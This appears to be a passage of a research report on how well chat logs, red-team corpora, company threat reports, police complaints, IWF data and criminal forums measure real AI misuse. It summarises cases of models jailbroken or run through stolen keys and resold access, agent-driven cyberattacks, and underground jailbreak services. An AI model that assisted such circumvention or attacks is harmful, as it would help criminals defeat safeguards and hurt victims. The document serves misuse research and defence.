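Brown and colleagues also think that most benchmarks are too easy to measure uplift. They define uplift as the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes with the help of a strong, guarded model, minus the share that a weak model without safeguards completes alone. If the weak model can already do nearly everything in a benchmark, the difference will be close to zero however badly the strong model's guardrails work. The questions in tests of dangerous knowledge are hard, but models seldom refuse them, so these tests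 can't show whether a guardrail works.

The researchers therefore looked for questions that weak models get wrong, models with safeguards refuse, and strong models without safeguards answer consistently. Of 4,800 model-generated candidates, only 50 biology questions passed every filter. These questions test uplift much better, but they cover a much narrower range of misuse, and the researchers don't claim that they show what people commonly ask.

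The argument that single-prompt tests would miss divided tasks is stronger than the evidence that such tasks are common. Brown and colleagues cite threat-intelligence reports, whose publishers choose the most notable cases, and their own experiments use a model in place of a human attacker. Neither the reports nor the experiments can show what share of misuse attempts people divide this way.

### Why red teams don't copy real proportions

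Red teams don't set out to represent how people actually misuse AI, so it would be unfair to criticise them for failing to do so. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which begins by asking what damage a product could do and then looks for ways to cause it. One of the paper's lessons is that red teaming differs from safety benchmarking, because benchmarks measure known kinds of harm while a red team also has to find new ones.

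For example, the team tested whether a language model connected to speech software could run a phone scam from start to finish. Records of past misuse would be a poor guide to such a risk, because people cannot misuse a capability before they have it. Some red-team prompts don't imitate misuse attempts at all. The team also played distressed users and other people with no bad intentions, since a product can harm them too.

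A benchmark that copied real proportions would be useless for rare harms. If one misuse attempt in 100,000 concerned biological weapons, a proportional sample of 520 prompts would almost certainly contain none. Giving every harm its own quota avoids this problem and is the sensible choice for testing how a model handles each one.

A few attempts by a skilled red team can also provide more evidence than thousands of benchmark prompts. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a team breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because the team is nine times as likely to fail against a safe model. A tester would need a perfect score on about 4,400 benchmark prompts to get equally strong evidence that a model fails on one prompt in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. But this advantage depends on knowing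 how often the team succeeds against both kinds of model, and companies almost never publish those rates.

The defence justifies the proportions in a red-team corpus better than it justifies the wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves recommend simple attacks over mathematically optimised ones, because real attackers are more likely to try the simple ones. They note that jailbreaks written by people circulate much more widely on online forums than the computer-generated strings of odd characters that some researchers produce. A red team still has to know how real attackers work to find the failures they will exploit.

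## AI companies' reports on the misuse they stopped

AI companies' threat-intelligence reports are the most detailed public accounts of how real attackers use AI. A company can follow a user's requests over weeks or months and search the internet for the results, so its reports often include who the users were and what they wanted, which is rarely clear from a chat log.

### From a first clue to a published case

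Some cases begin with the company's own detectors. People who run influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, use AI to plan them, choose targets and write material, and Anthropic has trained its systems to detect signs of this. Other cases begin with a tip. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, whose articles about African politics appeared under the name of a scholar who doesn't seem to exist. OpenAI began investigating the account after a lead from Meta. Anthropic found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

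Investigators then try to work out who is behind the accounts and where the AI's output went. In the African case, OpenAI found one of the articles on a Ghanaian news site. Someone had removed ChatGPT's dashes, apparently to hide the article's origin, and left the text garbled.

The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with AI-generated social media posts promoting a research institute that claimed to be based in Israel. OpenAI examined 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. The articles did not come from ChatGPT, so the conversations alone would have shown little more than people writing promotional posts.

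After a company identifies an operation, it bans the accounts, uses the case to improve its detectors, and often shares information with the authorities or other companies. It also decides whether to tell the public. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, from cyber operations to distillation. The chapter on influence operations contains nine cases. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. We don't know how many operations those accounts represent, but the company clearly publishes very little of what it stops.

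### Ordinary work for harmful purposes

Much of what the operators in these reports asked for would look harmless out of context. One network in OpenAI's February report, very likely in Cambodia, ran a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. OpenAI thinks it was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and romantic messages, and they automated part of the conversation with each victim. They also asked ChatGPT to analyse their accounts, help with their website and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. A second network posed as law firms that could recover money lost in earlier scams. It most often asked ChatGPT to translate messages to and from victims.

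A request for help with surveillance can look like routine software work. OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes a user who asked for the design of a system to collect social media posts by "key persons", store them and send out warnings. The user's account belonged to a group whose vocabulary suggested links to China's public security system. ChatGPT gave general advice about storing and managing data but none about collecting it.

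Anthropic reports that in the spring of 2026 a French-speaking activist used Claude to break into the systems of European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist then built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people connected to the targeted political movement. It combined the stolen files with tens of millions of records from other breaches, including national health identifiers. Anthropic files the case under cyber operations, although it could just as well count as surveillance. A tally of cases by harm therefore depends on how the company sorts them.

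The Central African operation used Claude for propaganda and personnel management. A Russian-speaking operator in the capital, Bangui, produced daily material for a local radio station that promoted Russia and attacked France. The operator also had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and recommend which staff to keep. When Claude pointed out that the staff scores rewarded political views, the operator kept the criteria but gave them neutral names. Claude refused to name real people as militants, which the operator wanted so that the security forces would target them.

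The mismatch between harmless requests and harmful purposes was greatest in a Russian operation that OpenAI calls Dark Clark, described in its October report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operators ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, headed by an invented woman named Mia Clark, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports on their work for their superiors, and only a minority of their requests were for fake material.

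A filter for harmful requests would probably not block a request for help with a work report. But the Russian group's reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that the group probably controlled the think tank (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). A detector that looks for evidence of an operation could therefore catch misuse that a filter for dangerous requests would miss. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had used AI as a shortcut and that "in this case it helped get them caught".

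Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to 6. The scale measures how far a campaign spread, not how much AI contributed to it.

| Operation | Company and report | Main use of the AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts criticising US technology policy and tariffs | OpenAI, June | Short comments and cartoons | 1 |
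| About 70 fake news sites | Anthropic, September | Writing and rewriting articles | 2 |
| Fake research institute | OpenAI, August | Social media posts | Low 3 |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | OpenAI, February | Comments and articles | Low 4 |
| Articles by an invented scholar of Africa | OpenAI, February | Articles and posts | Low 4 |
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | Anthropic, September | Scripts, posts and staff management | 4 |
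| Invented journalists writing about the US–Iran war | OpenAI, October | Pitching and polishing articles | 4 |
| Dark Clark | OpenAI, October | Internal reports | 5 |

The operation that spread furthest used AI mainly for paperwork and could probably have reached much the same audience without ChatGPT, so its rating of 5 is poor evidence of uplift. The Iranian case is better evidence. Its operators used ChatGPT to help place almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, and Linvill thinks they would have struggled to write so convincingly a few years ago. The operator of the 70 fake news sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. That operation would rank near the top if a company measured harm by the amount of text generated, even though it attracted hardly any readers.

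### The 832 banned accounts

Most threat reports contain too few cases to support percentages. The main exception is a study by Guru and colleagues of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The researchers summarised each account's activity, identified the methods mentioned in the summary, and matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, a long-established database of attackers' methods.

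Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) sought help with malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used AI to move through a network they had already breached. The median account used 16 different methods from the database. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The first of these figures means that 67% of the 832 accounts in the study prepared cyberattacks, not 67% of all the accounts Anthropic banned. The study left out every account banned for fraud, spam, sexual content or anything else unrelated to cyber activity, as well as cyber accounts with too little detail to classify. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a short summary of the study, calls the 832 accounts "just a subset" of those it banned in that period. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 alone, all within the study period. The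 832 accounts equal less than 0.06% of that number.

The correct reading is that 67.3% of the selected cyber accounts sought help with malware. To calculate the share of all banned accounts that did so, we would need to know what share of bans concerned cyber activity. If 1 in 100 bans did (an invented figure), and the selected accounts were typical of that group, about 0.7% of all banned accounts would have sought help with malware. The misreading also understates the malicious activity within the sample, because Anthropic had linked all 832 accounts to malicious cyber activity, including the 272 that didn't seek help with malware.

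WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain no coding agent sessions, so they miss the tool that most of these attackers used. But the 80% may overstate the share of cyber misuse that goes through agents, because the researchers selected accounts with plenty of detail. An agent session leaves a detailed record of commands and files, whereas someone who asks a chatbot two questions about malware leaves much less to classify, so the selection may have favoured users of Claude Code. Attackers who used only the ordinary chat interface had about the same risk scores as those who used the agent, so a team can't assume that misuse through chat is less serious.

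The study's ATT&CK categories also don't cover an AI agent linking the steps of an attack together and making decisions along the way, which is the behaviour Guru and colleagues consider most dangerous. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which an agent worked this way and carried out most of the attack itself. The attackers used 30 methods, as did many medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more. A count of methods would therefore miss what set the campaign apart.

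### Did the attackers become more dangerous?

The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second. Their risk score, which runs from 0 to 100, adds together the threat the attacker poses, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the damage that resulted or could have resulted. An account can therefore score well above zero even if there is no known victim. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

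Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. The share of sampled accounts that were medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%, so the odds rose from about 0.50 to about 1.28, a factor of about 2.5. The share would have risen by the same amount, with no change in who was misusing Claude, if higher-risk accounts had become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample relative to low-risk ones. This could happen if detectors improved mainly at catching serious attackers, or if investigators began to document those attackers' accounts more thoroughly.

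Better detection could also raise the scores directly. The score is based partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers and internal intelligence, so an account might have received a higher score in the second period only because Anthropic could see more of its activity.

Some evidence suggests a real change. Requests for help with work inside breached networks became more common, while requests for help with phishing and building tools became less common. Guru and colleagues also found more low- and mid-skill users asking for help with live attacks. Better detection in general wouldn't necessarily produce this shift, but better detection of live attacks would. The most common methods changed little, and the median number of methods was 16 in both halves of the year.

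The study's claim that more attackers are using AI has weaker support. A rising share of high-risk accounts in a selected sample isn't enough to show this, because the share could rise even as the number of attackers fell. To support the claim, Anthropic would need to publish how many cyber accounts it detected in each period, how much of its traffic it checked, and which detectors it used.

Guru and colleagues also found that accounts that used AI to move through breached networks had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The comparison is partly circular because the score rises with evidence of damage and of a large contribution by the model, and someone who uses Claude inside a victim's network is likely to leave evidence of both. A better test would use evidence that wasn't part of the score to check whether these accounts' victims suffered greater losses.

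### What companies can detect and document

To appear in a threat report, an operation has to pass three stages. The company must detect it, the investigators must gather enough evidence to describe it, and the company must choose to publish it. If the chances of passing these stages are d_i, e_i and p_i for harm i, the capture probability is

c_i = d_i · e_i · p_i

Suppose a company detects half of the state-backed espionage campaigns on its service, documents half of those and publishes one in five of the documented cases. It would then publish one espionage campaign in 20. If it detects a fifth of ordinary phishing campaigns, documents one in 20 of those and publishes one in 200 of the documented cases, it would publish one phishing campaign in 20,000. With these invented rates, phishing would have to be a thousand times as common as espionage for the two to appear equally often in the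 company's reports.

Companies are more likely to detect careless operators. In a few cases, workers in the Cambodian network told ChatGPT they were scam workers, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. The operators of Dark Clark described their activities in report after report. A more discreet group would write its reports elsewhere and use ChatGPT only for tasks that look innocent. OpenAI and Anthropic can't observe people who run an open model on their own computers.

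One case in OpenAI's February report shows how much a company can miss. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The status reports also described a much larger programme that relied partly on Chinese models and had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Without the status reports, OpenAI might have known only about the refused request.

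Companies sometimes see different parts of the same activity. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that automated much of its work with Claude and attacked hotel guests over Wi-Fi, and notes that Microsoft's threat-intelligence team had reported on the same method in July 2026. In the African influence case, the user also asked ChatGPT to write prompts for Google's Gemini and to edit an image that seemed to come from Gemini. OpenAI could see those requests, but only Google could see what the user had typed into Gemini.

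Stolen access creates another problem for account-level detection. Anthropic found that the French-speaking activist's campaign had run for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model. The keys belonged to Anthropic's customers, and the activist mixed the campaign's requests with their normal traffic. A company that judges users by their accounts could blame the customer whose key was stolen, or see a mixture of honest work and attacks and fail to recognise either user.

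Harms are easier to document when they leave public evidence. Influence operations have to publish their material, so investigators can search for a sentence that ChatGPT wrote and find it on a website. Scammers usually move victims to private messaging apps, where outside investigators can't follow. OpenAI's February report describes accounts, probably in China, that drafted emails offering paid consulting work to US officials and policy analysts. OpenAI suspected an attempt to recruit the officials and analysts but could not determine whether anyone had sent the emails.

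This may help explain the mix of cases in OpenAI's reports. Of the 12 cases in the February, June, August and October 2026 reports, nine are influence operations, two are scams, and one is the suspected recruitment attempt. A reader of only these four reports might conclude that most serious misuse of ChatGPT was political. A reader of only Guru and colleagues' study, which looked only at cyber accounts, might conclude that most serious misuse of Claude was cyber misuse. We can't tell from either set of cases how the two companies' users differ.

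Attribution (identifying who is responsible) can also favour cases that investigators already know something about. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner helped Anthropic find the Central African operation and confirmed the identities of those involved. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, an organisation that grew out of Wagner. A new group that no journalist or researcher had studied would be harder to identify.

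Even a well-documented case can rest on the offenders' own claims. OpenAI's main evidence for the Cambodian scammers' earnings is what they typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not confirm it. The Dark Clark reports are even less reliable because the operators wrote them to impress their superiors, and OpenAI found that they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI checked some of their other claims against news coverage. For example, the operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured a controversial nationalist leader. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place.

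### Why companies publish unusual cases

Anthropic chose notable and novel cases for its September report and says they "aren't typical misuse". It wanted to help other developers recognise similar activity on their own services and give governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats. OpenAI gives similar reasons. These are good reasons to publish unusual cases, because a security team learns more from a new kind of attack than from more examples of a familiar one, such as phishing emails.

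But choosing cases for their novelty makes the reports a poor guide to trends. If a company looks for something new every few months, each report will describe new behaviour even if most misuse stays the same. Anthropic writes that AI's role in cyber operations has become increasingly autonomous, and most of the cyber operations in its September report used AI to carry out or direct attacks. However, a team that selects the most notable cases would probably include many like these whatever the overall trend. The cases are good evidence that such attacks are possible and that several kinds of attackers now carry them out, but weak evidence of how often this happens. Anthropic also says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, so "novel" mostly means that AI was doing work people used to do.

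The companies may also favour campaigns that reached an audience. Johnson reports that few of the influence campaigns OpenAI tracks rate above 1 or 2 on the Breakout Scale, yet at least four of the nine in OpenAI's four reports rated 4 or higher. But OpenAI also published the campaign with the fake research institute, even though its posts had few views, partly because the campaign was elaborately constructed.

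OpenAI's June report shows how a company's own interests can affect which cases it publishes. It covers two groups of accounts, both probably in China, and neither attracted much of an audience. One produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* noted in its headline that this campaign had "achieved basically nothing". The other group criticised US tariffs and technology policy, and OpenAI connected it to accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

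As far as OpenAI could tell, the false claims about ChatGPT were not misuse of ChatGPT, because none of the accounts that spread them had posted text from its models. OpenAI linked these accounts to others that had posted such text because the two groups repeatedly interacted. The posts were relevant to the investigation, but they also harmed OpenAI's reputation, and its business depends on data centres.

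OpenAI argues that the campaigns matter because they show which messages Chinese operators are testing. It compares them to earlier campaigns against companies that mine and process rare earths, metals whose market China dominates. This is a reasonable argument for studying the campaigns, but we can't tell from it whether OpenAI would have devoted a report to an equally unsuccessful campaign against a supermarket chain, for example.

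OpenAI's view of its mission probably also affects which cases appear in its reports. In the June report, OpenAI says that its mission requires disrupting attempts by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" to use AI for repression or covert interference. OpenAI also doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, so operators there have to disguise their location to use it, which may give investigators another clue. We would expect this approach to produce a report with many Chinese and Russian cases, whatever other governments are doing. Anthropic's nine influence cases come from a wider range of places, including Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia and Europe. They involve private firms, domestic political operators and an opposition movement in exile as well as governments.

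Anthropic has interests of its own. Distillation, one of its seven areas of harm, directly threatens its business, whatever other dangers it creates, because it lets a competitor copy some of Claude's abilities cheaply. In its September report, Anthropic says that only one of the cases, which was a case of distillation, involved its most capable models. It credits the safeguards on its Mythos models with greatly reducing their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. That may well explain why it found no malicious cyber activity on them, but attackers may also have had less access to those models or hidden their activity better.

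Self-interest can't explain everything in these reports. Anthropic admits that attackers used Claude to break into companies and government systems and steal large amounts of data, and it reports that people with little skill can now do work that used to require a team. A company that only wanted to look safe would have left much of this out. But reporting how much attackers can do with Claude also advertises how capable it is, so candour can serve the company's interests too.

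Outsiders could judge these influences better if companies published totals alongside the cases. For each kind of harm, a company could say how many operations it detected, how many it investigated fully and how many it described in public. Warning people about new threats is a good reason to write about unusual cases, but it doesn't explain why a company wouldn't say how many ordinary ones it left out. Rough numbers would reveal little that attackers could use, especially if the company released them several months late and grouped the rarest harms together.

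## Evidence from police, victims, the press and criminal forums

An AI company can report only the misuse it sees. If someone clones a voice with another firm's software or runs an open model at home, OpenAI and Anthropic will have no record of it. But the victim may complain to the police, a journalist may write about the case, or the offender may talk about it on a forum. These sources can therefore reveal misuse that no chat log contains, but usually only if somebody notices the harm and realises that AI played a part.

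### Cases in the press

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, draws on media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers collected the reports with a monitoring tool that gathers material from news sites, blogs and social media, and also searched by hand for terms such as "deepfake", "GPT" and "malicious". After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, they had 191 cases.

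Two of the researchers read each report separately, noted the tactics it described, and settled any disagreements by discussion. Where they could, they also recorded who was responsible and that person's motive, though they describe some of the motives as educated guesses.

The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27%), followed by making money from products and services (21%) and fraud (18%). Harassment accounted for 6%. These percentages are shares of the 249 tactics in a table, although Marchal and colleagues call them shares of reported cases. One case can involve several tactics, so a campaign that used fake profiles, faked photographs and a cloned voice would count three times. The table also includes 37 entries for research demonstrations and tests, which are not misuse attempts. Excluding them raises the share for influencing opinion to 31% and for fraud to 21%.

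The study also recorded the medium involved in each tactic.

| Tactic | Image | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a real person | 4 | 3 | 28 | 21 |
| Creating fake online personas | 17 | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| Producing or spreading content in bulk | 15 | 24 | 4 | 1 |
| Fabricating evidence | 16 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Sexual images of adults without consent | 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Child sexual abuse material | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
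| All ten tactics in the study | 86 | 78 | 51 | 43 |

Text accounts for only 30% of the entries. Impersonation, the most common tactic, almost always involved voice or video. In one case, scammers used AI to imitate several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call and persuaded the worker to transfer $25 million. A log of text conversations would not contain the video, and the scammers might never have used a chatbot.

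Text filters could still help with some of these harms, because most of the cases involved models that take written prompts. A filter could check a request to an image generator before the model produces anything. But a team would need examples of such requests to train the filter, and text chatbot logs are a poor source of them.

The low share for text may also reflect what journalists can recognise. A fake recording of a politician is news, but a phishing email written by a chatbot looks like any other phishing email. Marchal and colleagues warn that the press favours sensational incidents and that their data may miss covert misuse, such as using AI to disguise malicious code so that it gets past security filters. Companies may also keep such cases to themselves.

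Jailbreaks give some idea of how much the press can miss. The study found only two attacks on AI systems outside research and classed neither as a jailbreak, though the researchers caution that the real number may be higher. Over much the same period, WildChat alone recorded thousands of jailbreaks. Most probably harmed nobody and were not newsworthy.

Only three of the 249 entries are cyberattacks, whereas Guru and colleagues later had hundreds of accounts banned for cyber misuse to study. Coding agents spread between the two studies, which may explain part of the difference, but attackers also have good reason to keep their use of AI out of the news.

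The press study included some behaviour that a chatbot provider might allow. For example, activists recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to lobby the US Congress, and small businesses filled online shops with low-quality AI-written books. Marchal and colleagues argue that such uses can do harm even if they break no rule. A guardrail trained to enforce a company's policy wouldn't necessarily stop them.

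Public databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, also collect AI incidents. They cover a broader range of harms than the press study, which left out accidents and malfunctions with no identifiable person behind them. A rise in their total incident count therefore wouldn't show that misuse had increased.

### Complaints about fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025, the center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses, based on totals of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion given by PPC Land, a trade publication. No earlier edition had counted losses from AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so there is no trend yet.

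The share of complaints that mention AI varies a great deal between crimes.

| Type of crime | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | Share | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million |
| Harassment or stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% | $1.4 million |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million |
| Romance and similar scams | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million |
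| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million |
| Phishing or spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million |

The FBI's full breakdown by crime accounts for only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints, so the rows understate the totals to some extent.

Phishing has the lowest share, even though writing a convincing email is one of the easiest things to do with a chatbot. Investment scammers often use fake videos of celebrities and executives, which a victim may later recognise as fake. Someone who clicks on a link in an email has no comparable clue that AI was used. It's also possible that investment scammers use AI more often than phishers do.

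Let u be the true share of scams that involve AI, and w the chance that a victim of such a scam mentions AI in the complaint. If victims never suspect AI wrongly, the share of complaints that mention it is

m = u·w

For investment fraud, m is 6%. This could mean that scammers used AI in half of these frauds and victims mentioned it 12% of the time when they did, or that scammers used AI in 6% of them and victims always mentioned it. We can't tell from the complaints alone which is closer to the truth.

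The FBI is too confident that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved in investment scams. It says this is demonstrated by the gap between losses from all investment scams, which exceeded $8 billion, and the $632 million in complaints that mentioned AI. But the same gap would exist if most investment scammers used no AI. The records from the Myanmar scam centre are better evidence for the FBI's view, because few of its targets could have known from the messages that the scammers were using AI.

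A team's priorities would also depend on whether it counted complaints or dollars. Investment fraud accounts for about 71% of the AI-related losses but a fifth of the complaints. The average loss in an investment complaint that mentions AI is about $145,000, compared with about $1,700 for extortion. People aged 17 or younger made 355 AI-related complaints, with total losses of $126,391. A team that ranked harms by money would give these complaints almost no weight, although threats and harassment can badly harm a child without costing much money.

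### AI-generated images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. Its analysts examine images on the web, whichever tool produced them, whereas AI companies' reports to NCMEC cover activity on their own services.

The IWF confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. In October 2026, the IWF announced that it had found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of the year, about 40% more than in all of 2025, according to the news article *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

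That comparison makes the growth in images look steadier than it was. The IWF's total for 2024 and 2025 together is 15,036, which implies about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them still images. In 2025 it counted 4,586 still images, so the number fell by about a third before it rose again. The 6,310 images don't establish the news article's claim that the volume of AI-generated material had already passed the 2025 total, which was 8,029 including videos.

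The IWF says its video count depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Its analysts also believe offenders moved from still images to video as better open models became available in 2025, although the IWF does not formally record this. Both explanations could be true, and the counts are not enough to separate them.

AI-generated images can also be hard to recognise. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025 were AI-generated. But many AI images no longer have the glossy look that used to give them away, and IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) says that analysts often identify an image as synthetic only because they know the victim it depicts. If they don't know the child, they may well record the image as a photograph. British law treats realistic AI images like photographs,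 so this mistake wouldn't stop the IWF from acting on the image, but it would lower the AI count.

The number of images also does not show how many people made them. Some offenders produce large sets of images of the same child, so one person can add hundreds to the total.

Children are better able to recognise faked images of themselves because they know whether they posed for a picture. In Britain they can ask for help through a service called Report Remove. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) records 397 reports in 2025 that included an image the child believed was fake, and 420 in the first six months of 2026. Analysts confirmed that 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports contained illegal material. They did not confirm that AI had produced it, and "fake" also covers ordinary photo editing. The service began asking about faked images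 in 2025, so some of the increase may come from children getting used to the question.

The IWF's analysts describe tools that ordinary chat logs don't cover. Some are "nudifying" apps, which remove the clothes from a photograph or turn it into a sexual video. Others are open models, which skilled offenders use on powerful computers. These offenders don't need an account with a major AI company, and no company can refuse their requests.

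The analysts also found companion chatbots that offered sexual conversations with simulated child characters and could generate illegal images alongside the text. Members of the public had reached some of these services through advertisements on mainstream social media. Companies on the open web therefore sell role-play similar to what UpGuard and Permiso found on exposed servers and stolen accounts. Because abuse is part of what these companies sell, they are unlikely to publish reports on misuse.

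### Attacks with open models and resold access

National cyber agencies learn about attacks from the organisations that suffer them. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

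The attackers used software that lets AI agents carry out the steps of an attack. Developers had built it for security teams, who test a network by trying to break into it. The NCSC said attackers were combining this software with cheap open models or with access to commercial models, sold without permission by illegal resellers.

Resold access creates much the same problem for account-level detection as stolen API keys do. The provider sees only the reseller's account, which several customers may share. When the provider bans that account, the customers can move to another.

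The thieves who found Permiso's decoy account in 2024 used it almost entirely for sexual role-play. The NCSC's description suggests that by late 2026 illicit access was also contributing to attacks on organisations in several sectors. Buyers who want role-play may still outnumber the attackers. The NCSC's evidence wouldn't show this, because an agency that investigates cyberattacks would have no reason to count those buyers.

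The NCSC's evidence is stronger on how attackers work than on how many there are, because "a marked rise" can't be compared with a company's count of bans. Some of the rise may also have occurred because victims learned to recognise the software. An attack that a person directs with occasional advice from a chatbot would be much harder to identify as AI-assisted, so the agency's evidence probably over-represents attacks in which agents do most of the work.

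The NCSC also said the attackers weren't exploiting any new weaknesses and the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The advantage came from speed, scale and lower cost. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. If that is right, a list of harms based on older crime records will still be useful for training a guardrail, but examples of how attackers word their requests will go out of date much sooner.

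### What offenders tell one another

People on criminal forums discuss tools with other offenders, so they have less reason to hide their purpose than when talking to a chatbot. Early research concentrated on what they sold. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) studied 212 malicious services built on language models and advertised in underground markets. It identified eight underlying models and 182 prompts for getting around the safeguards of public models. Some services ran uncensored models, while others jailbroke commercial ones.

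An opt-in log would contain almost no trace of these services. Their customers could ask for malware or a phishing email without writing a jailbreak, since the seller had already dealt with the safeguards. But the 212 services show what sellers thought they could sell, not how many people bought access or found it useful. Sellers also have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do.

The IWF's 2026 report also includes excerpts from dark-web communities where offenders who make abuse images celebrate how accessible and sophisticated AI tools have become. The excerpts are good evidence that some offenders value AI highly, but they can't show what share do, because people who tried the tools and gave up have less reason to join such a discussion.

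Forum posts also leave out much of what their writers know. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (Bossi, Saccani and colleagues, 2026) notes that offenders have become more aware that researchers collect their posts and have moved valuable discussions into private spaces. The study covers cybercrime in general, not AI misuse, but the same caution would affect what people reveal about AI.

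Bossi and colleagues built DarkBot, a system of AI agents that poses as an ordinary forum user and asks questions to draw out more information. They compared 20 discussions that DarkBot joined with 20 similar ones that it didn't. After a week, the discussions with DarkBot contained an average of 3.85 more pieces of threat information, such as details of attack methods. Any extra participant may have produced some of this difference by keeping the discussion going. In 104 live conversations, DarkBot also obtained details of ongoing data breaches.

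Researchers could use a similar system to ask offenders which AI tools they use, what for, and when they gave up on them. The answers would need checking, because people on these forums boast to strangers and may lie to anyone they suspect of working for the police. Researchers could compare a claim about a particular attack with the victim's records, but a claim that AI saved someone ten hours of work would be almost impossible to verify.

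## Which harms each source shows too much or too little of

The figures from chat logs, red-team corpora, threat reports and police records aren't directly comparable because they count different things. In WildChat, "sexual" is a label on a message, while "influence operation" in a threat report describes a campaign that may have lasted for months and produced thousands of messages. Comparing the figures first requires working out which labels and units can be converted into one another.

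### Converting labels and units

Even within a single kind of harm, the count depends on the unit used. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. This could count as one operation or as about 200 victims. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats as unsettled whether harm that one model causes to many people is one incident or many.

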